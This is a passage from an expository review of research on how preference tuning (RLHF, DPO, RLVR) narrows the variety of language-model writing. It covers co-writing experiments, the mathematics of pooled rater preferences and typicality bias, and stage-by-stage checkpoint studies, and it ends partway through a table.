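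In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone who asked for help with a given topic got ideas generated from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman tested how much of the result came from using a single prompt. They ran the original prompt about another planet thirty times, and the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had GPT-4o write plots as ten invented personas, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who likes comedy and technology. The average similarity was 83 between plots from different personas and 87 between plots from the same persona.

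Stories written with the personas' plots were no more alike than stories people wrote alone. The estimates showed slightly more variety, by about half a point in one condition and a third of a point in the other. With only 97 stories, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that a tuned model need not make its users' stories more alike. But somebody had to invent the ten personas, and people who type similar requests into the same chatbot are in much the same position as Doshi and Hauser's writers.

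Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, came closer to testing the effect of tuning itself. They hired 38 freelance writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. In each session a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 (davinci) and one with a version of InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), each on a different topic. When working with a model, the writer could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

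The writers relied on the two models about equally. They accepted roughly 70% of suggestions, and the model supplied 36% of the characters in the GPT-3 essays and 32% in the InstructGPT ones. Padmakumar and He compared the full text of essays on the same topic, as well as lists of key points that another model had extracted from them. In the table, higher similarity and fewer distinct key points mean less variety.

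| Measure | Alone | With base GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between lists of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Word overlap between whole essays | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Embedding-based similarity of whole essays | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Share of key points that are distinct, at one threshold | 79% | 78% | 74% |

InstructGPT's figures differ significantly from those for GPT-3 and for writing alone, while the overall difference in key-point overlap between GPT-3 and writing alone is not significant. The five continuations InstructGPT offered at a time were also more alike than GPT-3's, with an average overlap of 0.20 compared with 0.11. The phrases the writers typed themselves were no more repetitive with a model than without one, so the extra similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text.

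The differences are small partly because the essays mix the writer's points with the model's. In a typical assisted essay, about 40% of the key points came from the model. If we pick one point at random from each of two essays, both come from the model only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). At that level of use, even a very repetitive model would have a limited effect on the whole set of essays.

The comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT used the same pool of writers, topics, editor and sampling settings, and both groups made similar use of the suggestions. Each group shared a single model, but GPT-3 did not have the same effect as InstructGPT, so sharing a source was not enough to make the essays alike. A shared source makes essays alike only to the extent that it gives writers the same suggestions, and those from GPT-3, the base model, varied more.

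But the experiment doesn't show which part of tuning was responsible. InstructGPT had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and either could have narrowed its suggestions. The two models also weren't matched versions from one training run. OpenAI released them more than two years apart, so their base models may differ too. Even if preference tuning was the cause, the experiment can't separate the effect of pooling many people's preferences from the effect of using one person's.

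The finding that GPT-3 had no effect also needs qualifying. Essays written with GPT-3 score a little higher than unaided ones on the three similarity measures in the table, and the increase is 20 to 34% as large as InstructGPT's. With ten essays per topic in each condition, the results for single topics are uneven. Word overlap between whole essays differs significantly from that of unaided writing on seven topics with InstructGPT and on four with GPT-3.

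The similarity scores also aren't independent, because each essay's score depends on all the other essays in its group. Ordinary significance tests therefore make the results look more certain than they are. Padmakumar and He used such tests for similarity. For distinct key points, they instead shuffled whole essays between groups a thousand times, which avoids the problem. The essays written with InstructGPT still came out as less varied.

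None of the three experiments gave a control group of writers a shared set of ideas written by people. Such a control would show how much of the effect comes from sharing any set of examples, and whether a tuned model adds to it.

### How much of the model's text people keep

In each of the two early experiments, the model could do only one task, either offering a plot idea or continuing a sentence. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, let people use GPT-5 mini however they liked. They had 200 people write short stories and 400 write pitches for a digital camera, half of them with the model. They promised some participants a bonus for being more original than the others, and the rest one for technical quality.

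Of the story writers with access to the model, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many opened with some version of "I woke up in". People seldom submitted them unchanged. Measured by embeddings, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts. The final texts were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 tests. In the stories, the difference in wording had almost disappeared by the end, but the difference in embeddings remained. This fits the finding in *StoryScope* that a model's typical plot choices remain after its clichés are edited out.

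The bonus for originality is relevant to the social dilemma because it pays writers to differ from one another. It made the assisted camera pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures, though still less varied than those of people working alone. The stories also became more varied, but the difference was not statistically significant. Writers who were promised the bonus still used the model but kept less of its text, and the technical quality of their work was slightly lower.

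In the story study, the half of the assisted writers who kept the least of the model's text generally wrote stories as varied as those of people who wrote alone. But the writers chose how much to keep, so this half may have kept less because they had stronger ideas of their own. Participants who had used AI more before the study tended to keep more of the model's text.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a similar split when they asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They allowed 55 of them to use GPT-4o mini. About half of these either didn't use it at all or used it lightly, for facts or advice, and their essays resembled the control group's. The heavy users' essays formed a separate, tight cluster.

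In relative terms, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned access to the model but not heavy use. People without a firm view about money may have been the most willing to let the model write the essay. The researchers also used a language model to judge which essays were neutral. If the model did push essays toward neutrality, this may be because developers train models to be neutral on contested questions, rather than because of how models write prose.

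The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but were just as satisfied. They couldn't see that the other heavy users' essays had changed in the same way.

The stage at which a person takes part also matters. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. Raters found stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains, but the stories were less varied. When one person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the stories were as creative as those from all-AI chains and more varied, and the variety lasted through the later AI stages. When people did the revising instead, variety also rose but creativity ratings fell.

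Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people and models edit. People often cut or transformed parts of the story, while the models mostly kept what was there and elaborated on it. The ranking of the roles is provisional because each condition had at most 24 complete chains. Still, it suggests that because models tend to elaborate on what they are given, stories can stay more varied when a person supplies the starting point than when a model does.

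### Handing over a finished draft

Polishing an existing draft seems the safest use of a model, since the ideas and first wording are the writer's own. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this use on 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revisions with the students' own. This removes the self-selection that weakens the essay experiment.

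The students made small revisions that went in many directions, while the models made larger ones that all moved the essays the same way, even when told to make minimal edits. When asked for general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready.

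These revisions tended to move the essays toward supporting self-driving cars. They also made the language more emotional, with 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones. This doesn't fit the idea that a tuned model always makes writing more neutral. If raters' averaged preferences favor flat and hedged prose, the models should have toned the essays down. More adjectives and more emotion are closer to what Scott Alexander's hasty rater would reward, though the experiment didn't compare models before and after tuning.

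Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied style on a larger scale in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in Nature Human Behaviour. Their abstract mentions more than 880,000 texts and a fall of 21 to 50% in the variance of writing complexity, or how much texts differ in the complexity of their language. The text count and the fall come from different parts of the work. The researchers measured the fall by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer-science papers, all from before ChatGPT.

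In the main results, which cover twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text, variance in complexity fell significantly in ten, by between about 18% and 50%, and fell by an amount that was not significant in one. In the remaining combination, where Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, variance rose by 23%. Polishing usually makes texts more uniform in complexity, but the effect depends on the model and the instruction.

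Most of the 880,000 texts belong to an observational study of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts from 2018 onward. After ChatGPT's release, the variance of complexity declined significantly in all three, though in the abstracts it had already been falling for years. A higher share of apparently AI-written texts predicted lower variance some months later in the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not in the news articles. The method tests only whether one series helps to forecast another, so something else that changed over the same years could have caused both changes.

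Sourati and colleagues also report that the rewritten texts kept their meaning, which seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues. They base this on embeddings, by which 87% of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals. But Wan and Kalman used the same embedding model, and plots by different personas averaged 0.83 even though the plots shared little beyond a setting on another planet. Since such different plots score that high, a score of 0.95 shows that two texts cover the same matter in much the same way, but it probably wouldn't show that a student's argument about drawbacks and benefits had been reversed.

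### After the model is gone

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a seven-day laboratory experiment with 61 students, who were tested again 30 days later. Those who used ChatGPT had more creative ideas on each of the five days they had it. On the seventh day, without it, their creativity was back at its starting level, and it was still there a month later. But their ideas remained more alike than those of the control group, which suggests that the similarity doesn't come only from text that people accept from a model.

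*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) likewise found that people given strategies by a language model produced less varied ideas while they had the model and afterwards. De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis also found some carry-over, but they call the evidence preliminary because few studies have looked for it.

Similarity that lasts after people stop using the model would be hard to explain by tuning alone, because the model is no longer supplying any text. People may remember the examples they saw or the kind of answer that worked. Padmakumar and He saw no such change in the text their writers typed themselves, but nobody wrote more than three essays, and a session of three usually took less than an hour.

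## What theory predicts when many raters' choices are pooled

Padmakumar and He's experiment could not separate the effect of pooling many people's preferences from the effect of training on one person's. A made-up example shows how to separate them using the mathematics of preference tuning.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with any of four stories. Three are unusual: a farce about a bankrupt circus, a ghost story written as shopping lists, and a murder mystery narrated by the victim's parrot. The fourth is a plain story about a lighthouse keeper who finds an old letter. Each unusual story is the favorite of a third of the raters. Every rater ranks the plain story second and the other two unusual stories tied for last.

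When raters compare the plain story with the circus story, the circus fans pick the circus story and everyone else picks the plain one, which wins 2 to 1. The plain story beats the other two unusual stories by the same margin. Any two unusual stories tie, because each gets the votes of its own fans and half the votes of the remaining third of raters. The plain story wins all its comparisons, but it would get no votes if each rater named only their favorite story.

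The Bradley-Terry formula fits these results exactly if the unusual stories score 0 and the plain one scores ln 2, about 0.69. The exact optimum of preference tuning is

π* ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β)

where π_ref is the starting model's probability for a story and π* is the tuned model's. If the starting model is equally likely to write each of the four, the shares depend only on β:

| β | Plain story | Each unusual story |
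|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

The popular explanation is therefore possible in theory. Pooling the choices of raters who disagree about which story is best but agree about which is acceptable can produce a model that almost always writes the acceptable one.

Suppose the developer hires only one rater, a slightly careless circus fan who picks the circus story in two out of three comparisons with any other story and has no preference among the other three. The scores have the same spread as before, but the circus story now has the 0.69. With β = 0.1, the tuned model writes the circus story 99.7% of the time. It is exactly as repetitive as the pooled model, but not bland. In this example, pooling determines which story scores highest, and the small β determines how often the model writes it.

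Some pipelines increase the plain story's advantage before training starts. One keeps a comparison only if three annotators agree. If it draws the annotators at random, all three prefer the plain story to the circus story in 8 cases out of 27, and the circus story in 1 case out of 27. The plain story therefore wins 8 to 1 in the reward model's training data, instead of 2 to 1. Even at β = 1, the plain story's share rises from 40% to 73%.

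The plain story's success also depends on only a minority of raters preferring each unusual story to it. Suppose instead that six raters in ten prefer each unusual story to the plain one, and the unusual stories still tie with one another. At β = 0.1 the plain story's share falls to about 0.6%, and the model divides the rest evenly among the circus, the shopping lists and the parrot. The developer is still pooling the choices of raters who disagree, but the result is more varied and less bland.

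### Votes and strength of feeling

Raters in preference tuning choose between passages rather than score them, and pooling choices can give a different result from averaging scores. In a popular example, a quirky passage gets a 5 from one rater and a 2 from another, so it loses on average to a sterile passage that both give a 4. If the same two raters had to choose, the first would pick the quirky passage and the second the sterile one. The vote would be a tie, and the Bradley-Terry formula would give both passages the same score. If six raters in ten were like the first, the quirky passage would win the vote even though its average score would be only 3.8.

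A minority's strong preference doesn't help a passage win either. If four raters in ten give the quirky passage a 5 and the other six give it 3.9, its average is 4.34, but it still loses 6 to 4 to a passage the six prefer. A choice between two passages records only which one the rater likes better, not how much better, so high variance in ratings doesn't by itself count against a passage.

Adding a weak third passage, which every rater scores 3, restores part of the popular argument. The sterile passage always beats the weak one, but the quirky passage beats it only half the time, because the raters who gave the quirky passage a 2 prefer the weak one. Across all comparisons, the sterile passage wins 75%, the quirky one 50% and the weak one 25%. A single score per passage can't represent the quirky passage tying with both of the others when the sterile one always beats the weak one, so the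 best fit puts the quirky passage in the middle, about 0.76 points below the sterile one. At β = 0.1, if all three passages start out equally likely, the sterile passage ends up as more than 99.9% of the output, even though raters who compare it directly with the quirky passage are evenly divided.

This is an instance of a general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count, a measure taken from voting, is the average share of comparisons it would win against the alternatives. In the four-story example, the plain story's Borda count is 67% and each unusual story's is 44%. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each answer any score, and raters who see every pair equally often.

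The last assumption matters because the ranking can depend on which pairs raters see. If nobody had compared the weak passage with anything, the sterile and quirky passages would have tied. The pairs usually come from a model's own outputs, so a developer whose model writes many weak passages rewards texts that reliably beat weak ones, which may not be the best texts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals an average of percentiles. Each rater in effect ranks an answer against all the alternatives, and the pooled score reflects the answer's average position. However strongly raters feel about a story, they can place it no higher than the top and no lower than the bottom. This limits how much a minority can raise an unusual story's score by loving it or lower it by hating it.

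They tested the result on artificial items numbered from 0 to 1. Items below 0.8 were safe, meaning they were worth their number to every rater. Items from 0.8 upward were divisive. They were worth twice their number to half of the raters and nothing to the rest, so their average value was still their number. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the averages. When calculated for this setup, the Borda count ranks the most valuable divisive item, with an average value of 1, level with a safe item worth 0.45.

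If raters' deviations from the average opinion are random and spread in the same way for every answer, ranking answers by pooled votes gives the same order as ranking them by average liking. But a strange story probably divides readers more than a plain one, and in that case the two rankings may differ.

The pooled model may still have made the right choice. Suppose that every rater in the four-story example gives their favorite 10 points, the plain story 8 and the other two 5. The plain story averages 8 points and each of the others 6.7, so it is the best choice for a model that must write the same story for everyone. If each rater gives the plain story only 6 points, the unusual stories have the higher average, but the votes are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average liking using only anonymous choices, however many it has.

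In both cases, a model that had information about each reader's preferences could do better than either, because it could give every reader 10 points. Gwern's remark that the only suitable panel is the current user is based on this difference.

### How a majority becomes nearly every output

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens to the size of a majority. For a choice between two answers, if a share p of the raters prefers one of them, the tuned model's probability for that answer is proportional to

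π_ref × p^(1/β)

and the same holds for the other answer with 1 − p. At β = 1 and with an even starting model, the output matches the vote. At β = 0.1 the formula raises each side's share of the vote to the tenth power, and at β = 0.01 to the hundredth. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Raters who prefer the answer | Its share of output, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
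|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues apply this to wording as well as to opinions. They argue that even if a person hardly cares which of two synonyms a sentence contains, the tuned model would use one of them nearly all the time. This holds if raters' preference for one synonym is strong enough or β is near the bottom of its usual range. But if raters choose one synonym 51% of the time and β = 0.1, the model would still use the other in four cases out of ten. If raters are exactly indifferent, p is 50% and training doesn't change the starting proportions.

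Leans of the necessary size do seem to exist. In one HelpSteer set, answers with "rather than" had 37% higher odds of winning. If that reflected a real preference for the phrase, and a model started out equally likely to use it or not, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 would have "rather than" in 96% of answers.

Their paper also has an example that resembles the stock names in AI fiction. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on a public preference set, then asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. It often named the doctor Amelia. Majority amplification would explain this if raters had slightly favored the name or something associated with it, but the model had already been instruction-tuned, and nothing in the example shows that raters cared about names.

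Developers often want amplification. If 60% of raters recognize the correct answer to a factual question and the rest make mistakes, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this, since much of the disagreement in their data may be random error. But training with a small β amplifies a 60% majority equally whether the other 40% misread the question or have a different taste in fiction. A single β normally controls both how strongly training keeps the model's output varied and how strongly it keeps the model close to its starting point. Slocum and colleagues propose changing the training objective so that the two can be set separately.

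### What the starting model contributes

So far this section has assumed that the starting model has no bias toward any answer, but every real model has some. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines how that bias affects the trained model. The paper first considers training without a KL penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, the model that earns the highest average reward gives the first answer every time. The penalty prevents this by pulling the model back toward the starting model, but that also pulls it toward the starting model's biases.

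Suppose that the starting model writes the plain story nine times as often as the circus story and that raters prefer the circus story 2 to 1. With β = 1, the ratio after tuning is 9 × ½, or 4.5 to 1 in favor of the plain story. The tuned model still mostly writes the story that two thirds of the raters like less. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model is so lopsided that a minority's preferences, or even a majority's, are barely reflected in what the tuned model writes. They show that this can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, and that replacing the KL penalty with related measures of distance doesn't remove the bias.

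Xiao and colleagues also looked for such lopsidedness in real models. For each prompt, they generated two answers with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and compared their probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were more even. But they suspect that length explains much of this, since every additional word makes an answer less probable. Any particular 500-word story has a negligible probability, so sameness depends on the total probability of all the lighthouse stories compared with all the circus stories. Comparing two individual answers doesn't measure that.

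Raters' disagreement plays no part in the analysis by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They start from the same optimum and take the ratio between any two answers:

log (π*₁/π*₂) = log (π_ref,1/π_ref,2) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other if the two started out equally likely. This effect, called sharpening, is the same whether the 0.1 comes from a thousand raters, one rater or a program.

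By the same equation, a rare answer overtakes a common one when its reward lead exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio of the common answer's starting probability to the rare one's. If the starting model uses a name in one story out of a thousand, and stories with the name win two thirds of their comparisons, the name has a reward lead of 0.69. The tuned model would then use it in 0.2% of its stories at β = 1 and in half of them at β = 0.1.

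Strong optimization can therefore favor unconventional text, making a rare feature very common if it scores well. That would fit a name like Elara, which hardly occurs in human fiction. A name's final frequency would also be a poor guide to how much raters liked it, since the same two-to-one preference can leave the name rare or put it in half of all stories.

### Narrowing when all good answers score the same

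If two answers have equal rewards, the second term in the equation by GX-Chen and colleagues is zero, and the ratio of the answers' probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. If the starting model solves a problem algebraically fifteen times as often as geometrically, the optimal model will too.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of variety, because they call a result diverse only if every high-scoring answer has a high probability. By that standard, a model can be "collapsed" without having lost any variety. A comparison with the starting model is more relevant to why tuned models write less varied prose than base models. Compared with the starting model, the exact optimum for equal rewards preserves the relative variety of the good answers.

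Real training seems to reduce variety more than theory predicts. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that the optimum gives no incentive to change the relative probabilities of correct answers, yet several studies have found that models become less varied after RLVR. If so, the loss must arise during training, before the model reaches the optimum.

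Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way this could happen. A model learns from the answers it produces, so it gets more practice with those it already produces often. In their simplified setting, where a model chooses directly among a few outcomes, the logarithm of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

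p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is the current probability of an outcome and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one pulls ahead.

For example, suppose a model initially gives two correct answers 40% and 20% of the time, and a wrong one 40% of the time. Under this equation, when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the correct ones are at about 88% and 11%. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 8:1, even though a program marked them equally correct throughout.

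Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable, even with equal rewards and regardless of any KL penalty. Their equation supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. If every available answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change, so collapse requires some answers that earn less. A KL penalty also changes the quantity that training maximizes. With the penalty, the optimum for the three answers keeps the correct ones at 2 to 1, and a long enough run in this idealized setting would return them to that ratio. The mechanism more plausibly describes runs that have little or no penalty, or that stop early.

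A model could therefore settle on a few stories even if raters had no preference among them, as long as they preferred all of them to something worse. Training a model to avoid incoherent endings, for example, might narrow its range of plots even if no one compared the plots.

### A shared taste for the familiar

We can't tell from the votes in the four-story example why the plain story won. Three groups with different favorites produce a 2-to-1 result, but so would identical raters who all slightly prefer the plain story and each choose it two times out of three. The reward model and the tuned model would be the same in both cases. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that when a dataset omits who made each choice, infinitely many mixtures of raters could have produced the same vote shares.

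Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper best known for a prompting method that asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, propose that raters share a typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people come to like things through mere exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Their model adds this bias to the reward:

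r = r_true + α log π_ref

Here r_true is what the answer is really worth to the rater, log π_ref stands for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. (The paper includes an error term that depends only on the prompt and drops out, because it is the same for every answer.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π* ∝ π_ref × exp(r_true/β) × exp((α/β) log π_ref)

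and since exp((α/β) log π_ref) is just π_ref raised to the power α/β, the result is

π* ∝ π_ref^γ × exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1 and the bias has no effect. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and raising probabilities to that power makes large ones larger relative to small ones. Among answers of equal true worth, the tuned model therefore moves toward the ones the starting model was already most likely to write.

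In the four-story example, this can produce nearly the same result as pooling. Suppose all raters have identical tastes and think the four stories are equally good. The starting model writes the plain story 40% of the time and each unusual one 20% of the time. With α = 1, the plain story's reward is higher than each unusual story's by ln 2, so raters choose it 2 to 1, as before. At β = 0.1, γ is 11, and the plain story's share of the output is 2¹¹/(2¹¹ + 3), or 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for the three rival camps of raters.

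Unlike pooling, typicality bias has an effect only if the starting model is more likely to write some stories than others. If it is equally likely to write all four, they are equally typical and the bias favors none of them.

Zhang and colleagues present the bias as a cause in the data, whereas earlier explanations focused on the algorithm. But the effect of α is proportional to 1/β. With α = 0.1, γ is 1.1 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.01. A mild preference for the familiar has little effect under weak optimization but a very large one under strong optimization, so the result depends on both the bias in the data and the algorithm's settings.

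#### The estimate from HelpSteer

*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is positive using HelpSteer, in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher likelihood also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

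The estimate of 0.57 has to be converted before it goes into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimate is based on the average per token (a word or piece of a word). If all answers are 200 tokens long, the whole-answer coefficient is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, and γ is only 1.03 at β = 0.1. Without the conversion, γ would come out as 6.7.

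Even with a small exponent, the bias isn't trivial, because whole answers differ enormously in probability. In the Llama estimate, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical than its rival has 1.42 times the odds of being rated more helpful, so it wins about 59% of the time. By the arithmetic of majorities, β = 0.1 would turn those odds into a 33-fold advantage, on top of any lead the answer had in the starting model. This calculation treats the helpfulness ratings as the choices used in training and assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, so it shows that the bias could be strong enough to matter but doesn't measure the sharpening in any actual model.

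It is less clear whether the estimate measures a taste for familiarity. Pairs matched on correctness can still differ in many other ways. A base model assigns a low probability to answers with typos, broken sentences or digressions, and raters have good reason to find those answers less helpful. Part of α may therefore be ordinary quality that the correctness rating missed, but the derivation assumes that r_true contains all of the quality and log π_ref contains only the bias.

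The probability a base model assigns to a text also need not match how familiar the text feels to a reader. Repetitive text, for example, is very predictable to a model but not necessarily pleasant to read. Recent base models were trained on a lot of chatbot output, so they may assign high probability to a phrase that a human rater has rarely seen. The HelpSteer ratings concern helpfulness, and a rater who wants clear, conventional instructions for a tax form may want something quite different from a ghost story.

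The paper's appendix reports a broader check of how often five base models assigned a higher likelihood to the preferred answer in a pair than to the rejected one. The figure was 56 to 62% in HelpSteer 2 and two sets judged partly or wholly by models, but only 52 to 56% in a set of summaries that people had compared. This check didn't match the pairs on quality, so it can't isolate a preference for familiar text. The weak result for summaries suggests that the strength of any such preference varies with the task.

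The same mathematics works for any bias that raters share. Replacing log π_ref in the reward with a measure of how literary a sentence sounds in the first half second gives Scott Alexander's account of hasty raters. A small β would turn their mild preference for "echo" and "whisper" into a habit in the trained model. Unlike a bias toward typical text, which can only promote what the starting model was already inclined to write, a bias toward flashy phrases can promote ones that were rare.

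### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Several mechanisms lead to nearly the same concentration, so measuring how repetitive a tuned model is won't identify the cause. But the accounts make different predictions about three other things.

| Account | A model trained on one rater | The story most raters rank first | Where variety falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling of different tastes | Repetitive in that rater's own taste | Usually not the one the model writes | Preference tuning |
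| Shared bias toward familiar or flashy text | Formulaic in the same way as a pooled model | The one the model writes | Preference tuning |
| Strong optimization alone | Repetitive, in a direction set by small or accidental differences | Could be any of them | Preference tuning or RLVR |
| Imitation of example answers | Formulaic before the rater's choices enter | Could be any of them | SFT |

To test this with single raters, the developer would have to train several models, each on a different person's choices, and compare them. A single model would almost certainly be repetitive if β were small, and that result would be consistent with every account. If pooling causes the blandness, the circus fan's model and the parrot fan's model should differ from each other, and both should be less bland than a model trained on the same number of choices from a mixed crowd. If all of them write about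 the lighthouse keeper, the raters' disagreements weren't the problem. Each single rater has to be a person, because a model judge may already reflect a crowd's average taste.

Researchers can find out whether the favored story is a compromise or a shared favorite without training a model. They can ask each rater to rank several stories, record who gave which ranking, and see whether the overall winner tops many lists or comes second on nearly all of them. They can also show the same rater the same pair twice. In the four-story example, raters from the three camps would repeat their choice between the plain story and the circus every time. Identical raters who each choose the plain story at random two times out of three would repeat their choice only 56% of the time. Real raters will fall in between, and some may repeat a choice because they remember it.

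The third observation requires copies of one model from successive stages of its training. If its stories are already alike after SFT, raters' choices in later stages can't have started the problem. But SFT doesn't necessarily reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that whether variety rises or falls depends on the model and the dataset, and that some models start out more varied than the data they should match and move closer to it with fine-tuning. A loss of variety at this stage would therefore point to the particular example answers or the way the developer trained on them.

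Even that wouldn't fully rule out raters' preferences as a cause. Other assistants wrote most of Tülu 3's example answers, and those assistants had usually been preference-tuned. A model can pick up the lighthouse keeper from SFT because another company's raters preferred stories about him.

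## At which stage of training variety is lost

A checkpoint is a copy of a model at one point in its training. If a base model produces varied stories and a later checkpoint of the same model produces stories that resemble one another, the training between them caused the change.

Early comparisons seemed to point to preference tuning as the stage where variety is lost. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models gave less varied output after RLHF than after SFT, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base and tuned models on tasks that call for unpredictability, such as picking random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and writing creatively. The tuned models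 picked 7 too often, were almost fully predictable in some game positions, and produced writing that was pleasant but less original. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

Like Padmakumar and He's experiment, a comparison between a base model and a finished assistant can't show which stage of training reduced variety. Three studies from 2026 therefore followed models stage by stage. All three used OLMo 3, whose developer releases the intermediate checkpoints, but they found the main loss at different stages.

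### Finishing stories from The New Yorker

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model finish human-written stories. The checkpoints were the base model and the copies saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Of the stories, 3,023 came from The New Yorker, 230 from workshops in which 28 recruited writers responded to prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. Li and colleagues cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had every checkpoint write five continuations from each point. They compared these continuations with the author's own ending.

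To measure how a story moves between themes, the researchers computed an embedding for every sentence and the distance, or step, from each sentence to the next. A story that lingers on one subject and then leaps to another has a mixture of short and long steps. Its unevenness is the standard deviation of the steps divided by their average. For the New Yorker stories, unevenness was 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below after SFT and 22% below after DPO, and it stayed there after RLVR. The final model's steps were more equal in size than the human ones but slightly longer on average, so the model was not simply moving less between sentences.

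The base model's 8% shortfall depends on where the story was cut. At the 40% mark, which leaves the most to write, the base model scored 0.106 and the human authors 0.107. SFT lowered the score to 0.098 and DPO lowered it to 0.082, so DPO removed about twice as much unevenness as SFT. At the 90% mark, the base model scored 0.075, lower than any later checkpoint. In the workshop stories, the base model matched the human authors and all of the loss occurred during SFT.

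Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to label the main emotion of each sentence. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The table gives the share of sentences in the New Yorker endings.

| Emotion | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
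| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

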